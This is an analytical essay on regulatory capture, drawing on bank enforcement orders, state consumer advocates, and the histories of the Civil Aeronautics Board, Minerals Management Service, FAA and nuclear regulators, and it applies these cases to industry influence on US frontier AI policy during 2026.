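Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared regulators' behavior before and after the law made their orders public. They could identify many of the earlier secret orders because regulators had to publish a notice when they lifted an order after the change. After the change, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signs of trouble that the public could see. In the 2019 draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, before the change a bank with a high share of bad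 loans was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with a low share, and afterwards it was 1.81 times as likely.

This is better evidence than the meeting logs that openness changes how officials behave. But the law took effect during a wave of failures among American savings banks, when regulators had more reason to act anyway. The method also misses secret orders that regulators lifted before August 1989, and this omission would exaggerate the increase. However, the effects were stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which a national banking crisis doesn't easily explain.

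Publication also had drawbacks. The orders became longer and more complex and used more standard phrases, perhaps because officials were now writing for critics and courts. In the 2019 draft, deposits at banks under published orders fell by 3.2 to 7 percent relative to deposits at banks under secret orders. In a 2020 draft, which Chicago Booth summarised, banks under published orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail and failed almost nine months sooner. Closing a hopeless bank earlier can save the insurance fund money, but frightened depositors can bring down a bank that would have recovered.

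Relying more on visible signs would be particularly risky in AI. A regulator worried about its reputation might respond quickly to an incident in the news but neglect a dangerous ability that only its own testers could find in an unreleased model.

### Paying someone to argue back

Depositors read enforcement orders because their own money is at risk. Most people have much less reason to study a regulator's files, so in electricity regulation 33 American states have paid a public office, the consumer advocate, to do it for them. In a rate review, a state commission holds hearings and decides what return an electricity company may earn on its shareholders' investment. The advocate is separate from the commission and has a legal right to see everything the company files. It can call its own witnesses and appeal the decision in court. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget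 of $1 million to $2 million.

In 2006 the Illinois company Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 percent. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission rejected the board's number but praised its approach and allowed 10.045 percent, less than the 10.19 percent the commission's own staff had recommended. Commissioners can't simply ignore such evidence, because a court may overturn a decision that the record doesn't support.

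Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, analysed all 1,349 major electricity rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed returns that were 0.45 percentage points lower on average. This reduced an average company's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 percent. Companies in these states also asked for fewer reviews, apparently because they expected stricter treatment.

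States that created consumer advocates tended to have faster-rising fuel costs and narrow Democratic majorities, either of which could have led commissions to favour consumers anyway. Fremeth and colleagues look at changes over time and use a statistical technique meant to separate the advocate's effect from these differences. This makes their estimate more credible than a simple comparison of states, but less credible than an experiment.

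In a state with four average companies, a consumer advocate's office that costs at most $2 million would move about $32 million a year from shareholders to customers. Because this is a transfer, society as a whole doesn't gain the $30 million difference. Cutting returns too far could also discourage investment, though by one estimate the returns that American commissions allow have exceeded what investors require by one to five percentage points. The advocates also shifted some of the remaining costs from households to commercial and industrial customers.

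No study directly compares disclosure with a funded advocate, but this one comes close. Rate reviews involved public hearings whether or not a state had an advocate, so the 0.45 points approximate what a paid opponent adds to an already open process. The White House logs also suggest that openness alone has limited effect, since industry still supplied most of the visitors long after the meetings became public. Olken's experiment in Indonesia found that a guaranteed audit reduced theft, while inviting villagers to meetings did little.

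Publication alone is likely to work best where readers already have a strong interest in the information and some power to act on it, as large depositors do. Insurers and business customers might use published AI test results in this way. People who face small or distant risks from AI are more like household electricity customers and would probably need someone to act for them.

### An advocate for AI oversight

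An AI advocate's constituency would be harder to define. Electricity customers generally want lower bills, but even experts disagree about what AI regulation should achieve. An advocate who pressed for longer safety tests would annoy customers who wanted cheaper models sooner. Legislators would have to give the advocate a narrow task, such as preventing serious accidents, or fund several advocates with different tasks.

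An AI advocate's office would also cost more than its electricity counterpart. If experienced AI testers earn $720,000 a year at a developer, a $2 million budget would pay for fewer than three of them. The staff couldn't check a developer's claims from a public summary, so they would need access to confidential results and unreleased models, with penalties for leaks. Politicians appoint most electricity advocates, and an AI advocate whom a president could dismiss would be easy to silence.

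The electricity advocates are effective partly because of the commission's procedures. They know when a decision is coming, they see the company's evidence, and they can appeal if the commission ignores their own. A voluntary accord has no such procedures, so if Congress funded an AI advocate without creating a regulator, the advocate's staff would have to ask for meetings, as other lobbyists do.

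## Case histories of captured agencies and their reform

Studies of rate reviews and enforcement orders isolate the effect of one safeguard across hundreds of decisions. The history of a single agency can't separate causes as cleanly, but it can show how officials came to favour an industry, who was harmed, and whether the reforms lasted. Critics have called all four American agencies below captured, though the term fits some much better than others.

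### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 an airline needed a federal certificate to fly between states, and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) came to decide which airlines got one and what fares they could charge. In an Alpena News column that uses the board as a warning against AI regulation, Erick Erickson writes that companies take control of the people who enforce the law. The airlines hardly needed to do this, because they had lobbied for the 1938 law, which let the 16 major carriers already flying keep their routes and required regulators to promote the industry.

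The board then protected those carriers more than the law required. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business and granted none. In the early 1970s it also quietly stopped considering most requests from existing airlines for new routes.

Passengers paid higher fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation. The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so its fares can be compared with those of airlines that flew only inside California or Texas. In 1974 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while the slightly longer trip from Boston to Washington cost about $42. Since the regulated airlines couldn't compete on price, they spent much of the difference competing on flight frequency, which left many planes half-empty.

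Economists had been making this comparison since the 1960s, with little effect. In 1975, when inflation had made prices a political issue, Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings at which board officials had to defend their record in public. Presidents Ford and Carter then appointed chairmen who wanted more competition. Carter's appointee, the economist Alfred Kahn, began approving discounts and new routes in 1977 under the existing law. Congress voted for deregulation in 1978, although most large airlines had opposed it. The board closed at the end of 1984.

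Capture lasted almost as long as the agency did, but it ended within about three years of the first serious public inquiry. Kennedy's staff could point to an airline outside the board's control that flew a similar distance for half the price. Critics of a captured AI regulator would rarely have such a clear comparison.

The average fare per mile fell by about 30 percent after inflation between 1976 and 1990, though fares had also been falling before deregulation as jets replaced propeller aircraft. Many of the new airlines failed or merged. The Department of Transportation, which inherited the board's power over mergers, approved two large ones in 1986 despite the Justice Department's objections.

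The Civil Aeronautics Board is the clearest case of strong capture among the four agencies. Abolition suited it because its main work was restricting airline routes and fares. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for safety, so Congress could close the board without touching the safety rules.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after an independent commission found that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in unpaid oil and gas royalties. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their drilling. Graham and Reilly (2011), who had led the national commission on the 2010 oil spill, told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that demand for revenue and industry pressure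 for faster permits had often pushed the agency to put those goals above safety.

Some safety inspectors were also close to the people they inspected. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), a report by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, found that taking gifts from oil and gas companies had been common at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Two inspectors had flown to a college football game on a private plane as guests of a contractor's manager. One of them wrote in an email that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In the summer of 2008, an inspector carried out four inspections on a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

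The district manager explained that inspectors and oil workers had grown up in the same towns and hunted and fished together. A rule about future jobs would not have ended those friendships. But enforcing an existing rule did reduce the gifts, which dropped sharply after the agency fired a regional supervisor in January 2007 for accepting one.

In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The companies made the immediate mistakes, including misreading a test that showed the cement seal had failed. But according to Graham and Reilly, no federal rule specified how to run that test or what counted as passing it, and regulators lacked the money and expertise to deal with other causes.

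Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, argues that most observers asked why the industry had captured the Minerals Management Service (MMS) without seriously examining the extent of that capture or how much it contributed to the Deepwater Horizon spill. He notes that the scandals that drew the most attention, which involved sex and gifts, happened mainly in the revenue division. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports his point that this division was separate from the offshore regulators in both location and function. The revenue staff worked in Colorado and struggled even to get production data from their colleagues near the Gulf.

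Carrigan also argues that voters and politicians wanted more drilling. Congress waived royalties on many deep-water leases in 1995, before companies had the technology to drill there safely. By his count in *Reform in Real Time*, regulation was a substantial topic at 22 of the congressional hearings where the agency's staff testified between 1982 and 1995, and at only one between 1996 and 2009. In March 2010, a month before the explosion, a Gallup poll found that more Americans gave priority to producing energy than to protecting the environment.

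The Lake Charles findings weaken the first part of this argument, because those employees were safety inspectors. However, the investigators did not connect the gifts to the Deepwater Horizon, and most of the gifts predated 2007. The second part is stronger, but oil companies supported the push for more drilling, so some of the pressure that Carrigan attributes to politicians may have started with the industry. If so, the most important influence passed through Congress, and reorganising the agency could not have removed it.

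A month after the explosion, the Interior Secretary split the agency into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. Moss and Carpenter cite this as an example of dismantling a captured agency and starting again, but Carrigan found that little changed in practice. The revenue division was already separate, and the two offshore bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system. Planners identified 49 points at which the two would still depend on each other.

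The new safety rules probably mattered more. They tightened requirements for well design and testing and made companies adopt formal risk-management plans. The agency had discussed such plans with the industry since the early 1990s but made them compulsory only after the spill. Formal procedure also slowed the regulator. A federal court overturned the first ban on deep-water drilling as too broad, and later cancelled a safety directive because the agency had issued it without inviting public comment.

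Graham and Reilly wanted Congress to create an independent safety authority whose head would serve a fixed term spanning more than one administration. Instead, a secretary's order separated the leasing and safety bureaus, and a later secretary could reverse it. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that people who had investigated regulation in the Deepwater Horizon period warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight.

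The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves the revenue office separate and keeps the safety rules introduced after the spill. Its stated reasoning is that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the agency's organisation. The national commission's leaders told Congress about those failures, but they also described the agency's conflicts of interest. The new director has until about April 2027 to settle the structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement.

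### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

The FAA must approve the design of every new airliner and then certify each finished plane, but it leaves much of this work to the manufacturers. Under delegated certification, selected Boeing employees check the company's designs and planes on the government's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA says that it has never let companies certify themselves, that delegation gives it more technical expertise, and that Congress has repeatedly told it to delegate more.

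The arrangement failed with the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Boeing added software called MCAS that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and the pilots' manual didn't mention MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

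After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA as well as Boeing's technical and management failures. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the staff found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's urging, and that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell the agency about safety problems.

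These findings describe two different failures. When managers overrule their experts at a company's request and the public is less safe as a result, the case comes close to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that withholds information deceives the regulator without capturing it. Delegation made the deception easier because the people who knew most about the plane depended on Boeing for their careers. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, the rules themselves were partly at fault.

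Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and to review the assumptions behind critical new systems before delegating work on them. Manufacturers must disclose such systems, and the law penalises managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA.

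In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing when the plane left the factory. Neither Boeing nor its critics could blame the FAA's delegation of authority to the company, because the FAA itself had issued the final certificate for every 737 MAX since 2019. But a government inspector looking over a finished plane can't easily see bolts behind a cabin wall. The FAA then limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and sent more inspectors into the factories.

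From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the final certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the quality findings were comparable, and it returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026. This was a sensible test, similar to the rotation of bank examiners, but Boeing knew that the results would decide whether it regained the authority. Boeing also builds only a few hundred planes in eight months, so a defect that affects one plane in a thousand would probably not have appeared.

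The FAA has kept more of the work of reviewing designs. In August it approved another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, after a review of almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and other safety-critical areas. The main lesson it drew from the crashes seems to be to delegate routine checks but keep judgements about new systems.

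This distinction would matter for AI, where developers also know their systems better than any official. A regulator could let a developer run standard tests but examine unfamiliar abilities itself. It would need enough expert staff to recognise which abilities were unfamiliar, and the FAA's record with MCAS suggests that a company may play those down.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

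In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to protect the public from the plants' dangers. Companies had less need to press for leniency than in the other cases, because the agency wanted the industry to succeed. In the mid-1960s the AEC chose not to publish an updated study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill tens of thousands of people, and it did not release the study until 1973.

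Outsiders exposed much of the problem through formal procedures. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's handling of environmental reviews made a mockery of the law. The next year, the agency held long hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactors. Critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined witnesses, and some of the AEC's own researchers testified that they doubted the evidence for the systems.

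No reactor disaster had occurred, so the harm was mostly unresolved safety questions and lost public trust. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

The new structure didn't immediately change the staff's outlook, because most of the AEC's regulators moved to the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the agency. That year the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Graham and Reilly presented it as a model for oil companies, to supplement government oversight rather than replace it.

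In 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

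Other critics say that the NRC is too strict. No reactor that an American utility ordered after 1974 went into operation until 2023. Regulation was only one reason, along with slower growth in demand, high interest rates and construction overruns. Both criticisms could be right. Closing a working plant costs its owner money every day, so the owner has a strong reason to resist, while the companies and customers harmed by delays to a new design may never notice what they lost.

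The NRC's work again includes some promotion of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. These changes came mostly from politicians who wanted more nuclear power, so they are more like the pressure Carrigan describes in offshore drilling than a private favour to a company.

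### Separating promotion from regulation

There is only modest evidence that an agency regulates an industry better once it no longer has to promote it. The NRC inherited its predecessor's outlook along with its staff. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a fatal crash in Florida. More than 20 years later, FAA employees still thought management was more concerned with helping the industry achieve its goals, according to a survey reported by Axios.

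*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2017) challenges the common view that competing missions caused the American housing crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to The Regulatory Review, Carrigan does find that federal agencies with both regulatory and other tasks perform worse on average. But he thinks the difficulty of coordinating several tasks may explain part of this, and splitting an agency can make coordination harder. At the Minerals Management Service (MMS), for example, the distance between divisions made the agency worse at collecting royalties.

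Separation also does nothing to stop pressure from political leaders. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency with a safety mission. Its enforcement changed with its political leadership and with public attention to mine accidents, in ways that industry influence didn't explain.

Governments should probably still separate the two tasks, because separation removes one excuse for leniency and makes someone clearly responsible for safety. A statute would make the separation last longer than an order like the one that split MMS. The same question arises for AI, because the American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

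### Cases chosen because they failed

Because inquiries usually follow disasters, case histories make capture look more common than it is. Suppose that industry has captured 200 of 1,000 agencies, and that a disaster occurs under 10 percent of the captured agencies and 2 percent of the others. Investigators who looked into every disaster would examine 36 agencies and find that 20 of them, or 56 percent, were captured, although only 20 percent of all agencies are.

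Hindsight adds to the problem. After a rig explodes, an investigator will treat a fishing trip between an inspector and an oil worker as part of the explanation, but similar trips may have taken place in districts with good safety records. Carpenter and Moss cite MMS as one example when they warn that plausible stories of capture fall far short of proof.

The selection of cases can also make informal oversight look better than it is. When an industry without a regulator causes a disaster, people blame the companies or bad luck, because there is no agency to accuse of capture. Histories of captured agencies therefore can't show that an industry would have behaved better without a regulator. After the oil spill and the 737 MAX crashes, the main proposals were for stronger or better-organised safety regulation, which suggests that few people thought those agencies were worse than having no regulator.

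The agencies also left unusually good evidence of their failures. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The Lake Charles investigators read hundreds of inspectors' emails, and the Three Mile Island commission could compel witnesses to testify. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, however, had no subpoena power, so its chief counsel had to persuade the companies to cooperate.

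Congress can demand documents from companies even where no regulator exists, but it would find no inspection reports there, and no objections from officials overruled by their managers. Where such records do exist, someone still has to look at them. Only one employee reported gifts or paid travel on the MMS Gulf region's annual disclosure forms for 2005 to 2009, and investigators had to interview staff and read their emails to learn how common gifts had been. They started in October 2008 after an anonymous letter and finished their report on 31 March 2010, 20 days before the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

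## How companies have influenced AI policy without a regulator

American policy on frontier AI is less well documented than the regulation of oil rigs or aircraft, because Congress has never created an agency that would have to keep records of it. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, lobbying reports and news stories that often rely on unnamed officials. It shows more clearly what companies tried to do than what they achieved.

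### What policy experts noticed

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The forms of agenda-setting they mentioned most often included companies arguing that regulation would mean losing an AI race with China, and offering their own safety policies as a model for law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, where they know far more than their opponents.

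Lobbyists also used private meetings and dinners, and one interviewee said that politicians feel refusing to meet a lobbyist would be a snub. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Companies also managed information, mostly by withholding it. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

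The weak rules the experts feared included exemptions for particular companies and requirements that fell on businesses using AI models instead of on the models' developers. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition. One of them, an economist, said that worrying about barriers to entry made no sense when training a model costs a billion dollars.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. They gave these views before the events of 2026.

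### Counting influence in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage for signs of industry influence. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss reports about AI regulation, and the team listed 27 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. They then applied the list to 100 articles, of which 25 were picked at random from a pool that researchers had collected and 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three AI summits and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act.

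The researchers found 249 instances, most commonly efforts to shape public debate and the evasion of existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

The counts depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' pool but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Reporters can cover a speech or a lawsuit more easily than a private meeting, so a mechanism that rarely makes the news could still matter a lot. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers, they agreed completely on 21 articles and had no answers in common on 35.

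Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much the mechanisms changed policy. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, most of the 249 instances are therefore attempts at influence, and some, such as a company complaining in public about a rule, are ordinary politics. Birhane and colleagues still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than their data support.

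### Money for lobbying and elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They spent about $7.5 million from July through September 2026, nearly 60 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The total leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which lobby on many subjects besides AI.

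Lobbying reports don't show what a company asked for, which matters because the companies disagree about regulation. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, as saying that all of the money is on the side of no regulation. But POGO also notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

Companies and their executives also paid for election campaigns through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The largest, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in early 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want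 stronger AI rules. These early figures don't cover the full midterm campaign, but they suggest that opponents of strict regulation had far more to spend.

Campaign money may influence politicians who never receive any of it. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. That choice could discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar laws. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials had interpreted Andreessen Horowitz's earlier promise to fund like-minded candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

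### The signing that Trump cancelled

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. White House officials then drafted an executive order that would let the government examine such models before release. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of the companies' leaders. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air.

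Trump said publicly that he had postponed the order because he disliked parts of it and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that between the evening before and that morning, Trump had spoken with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March. Other unnamed sources told Semafor that the three men had persuaded the White House to call off the order.

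One of Axios's sources, however, said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the callers may only have encouraged him to do what he already wanted.

The companies disagreed among themselves. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting system. The episode is therefore better evidence that a few well-connected people could reach the president than that the industry as a whole got its way. Supporters of stricter rules also tried to influence him, though their timing was worse than the callers'. A few days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had urged him to make testing mandatory, in a public letter that anyone could dispute.

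### The June order and its secret framework

Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The text was nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico had published in May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted, and it cut the government's access before release from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, so they got most of the reduction they sought.

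It isn't clear that this harmed the public. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a 90-day wait would have been a real drawback in a fast-moving field, and they doubt that the government's testing centre had the staff to use the time well.

Some accounts go further, such as Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026), which describes a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary under industry pressure, after companies contact the government. The May episode doesn't fit this pattern, because the leaked draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute. The lack of a statute explains the order's weakness at least as well as the phone calls do.

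Just Security argues that the order suits the largest developers anyway. The order tells officials to design the testing framework "with AI developers" and names no other outside group. It also lets the government and a developer choose "trusted partners" to get early access to a model, without saying what makes a partner trusted. A law firm advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen. Companies that expect officials to listen to them may prefer giving those officials wide discretion to having a law that treats all companies alike.

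The framework was due at the start of August. The administration reportedly finished it then, but the Center for American Progress notes that the administration declined to publish it. Even some of the companies seem not to have known what it contained. Common Dreams quotes a CNN reporter whose industry sources had not seen draft details a few days before the deadline, although an official said the work was complete. The Information (2026) reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

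Officials have good reason to keep some tests secret, since a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published the thresholds that trigger an export review, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The same approach would let AI developers know in advance whether a model was covered, and would let outsiders notice if the threshold moved after a meeting with industry.

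### Nineteen days without Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter placing export controls on them, the Cato Institute reports. Anthropic said the letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate those users from the rest, so it shut the models down for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

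The reasons for the shutdown are much less certain. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out that the shutdown went against the approach Trump had just announced. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

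According to Transformer, a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so its interest in the outcome is hard to determine.

Before officials acted, Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The firm asks how voluntary the new review process really is. Transformer could not tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or to hurt a company they disliked.

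The controls ended after 19 days. That same summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. Lawfare reported in October that it had done so at the government's request. De Mooy sees no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

Anthropic had some grounds for a lawsuit. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation, and that letting someone use a model may not count as exporting it. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill also have reason not to sue.

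Critics of AI regulation were among those who objected. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, by an opponent of licensing, argues that the episode shows why Congress should pass a law with clear standards. It also suggests that Anthropic might count the precedent as a partial win, because the company has called for licensing before release. That would be a damaging way to win. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but not in this way.

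### The August call about a regulator

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI, and some White House officials took up the idea. They briefed Trump and several companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, in mid-August. Trump then spoke with Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August.

Two unnamed people gave Business Insider different accounts of Zuckerberg's call with Trump about a proposed national AI regulator, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026). A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the proposal. The other person said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change his position and asked only that anyone appointed to the body share Trump's approach to AI, which favours light regulation. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan*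 (2026) reports that Trump placed the call. Meta declined to comment.

The second version is milder, but it may matter more to the case for a regulator, because a company that helps choose lenient officials can weaken an agency before it opens. If Congress created the agency by statute and required the Senate to confirm its leaders, critics could at least question the nominees in public.

By early December the government had not created the body. Zuckerberg's objections may have contributed, but the White House was already divided and Congress had passed no law, so the call alone can't explain the outcome.

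### The accord of 29 September

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a run of safety failures at AI companies. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also mentions future laws or regulations, without specifying what they might contain.

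The signatories interpreted the agreement differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only a start, while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Unlike the testing framework, the accord has a public text, so journalists can compare the companies' promises with what they do. Nobody can sue a company just for ignoring it. The Federal Trade Commission could in theory act if a company misled customers by claiming to follow it, though Trump, who brokered the accord, has removed the commission's Democratic members. There is no public record of the negotiations, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies removed stronger commitments from earlier drafts.

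### The administration's case for voluntary agreement

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits America's lead in AI to its industry and to the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. It presents cooperation as the quickest way to get secure technology into use against foreign threats. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that strict early rules would have stifled the internet, and that the government can already test models because developers have agreed to it.

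Voluntary testing has some advantages. The leading developers were submitting models for testing before any order required it. The parties can also revise an agreement within weeks when the technology changes, and a company may speak more frankly to a tester who can't punish it.

The events of June weaken the argument, because the government abandoned cooperation almost as soon as it had promised it. Developers now have to consider that showing officials a dangerous ability could lead to a shutdown without a hearing. Short and Toffel's study of industrial plants points to a similar problem. Plants that promised to police themselves under an explicit threat were less likely to follow through. A law specifying when the government could block a model would make the risks of cooperating clearer to developers.

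### Regulation by the president

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) examines cases in which presidents regulate the economy directly, using their own powers in ways that Congress did not clearly intend. President Biden did this for AI by invoking the Defense Production Act. The Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to invite public comments on most binding rules, doesn't apply to the president, and courts defer to presidents more than to agencies. A review in Jotwell highlights the paper's point that the president alone decides which interest groups to consult.

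The events of 2026 fit this description only partly. The June order imposed nothing on companies, and the Commerce Department, not the president, sent Anthropic the letter. But influence still worked as Meyer and Sitaraman would expect, because the people who had it were those the president called or whose calls he took.

They also argue that the Supreme Court has encouraged presidential regulation by making it harder for agencies to defend ambitious rules. This is awkward for supporters of an AI regulator, because the procedures that make an agency easy to challenge also make it slow, and a president in a hurry may go around it. To ensure that decisions follow those procedures, Congress would have to create the agency and also limit the president's other powers over AI companies.

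### Favours and coercion

| Episode in 2026 | Public record | Formal way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled signing, 21 May | Trump's remarks and a leaked draft | None |
| Executive order, 2 June | Full text | The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court |
| Export controls, 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's statement, but no published findings | A lawsuit by Anthropic on narrow grounds |
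| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No published criteria | OpenAI could have refused |
| Testing framework, August | No published text | Developers can decline to take part |
| Call about a regulator, August | Press reports | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | One-page text | None for breaking a promise alone |

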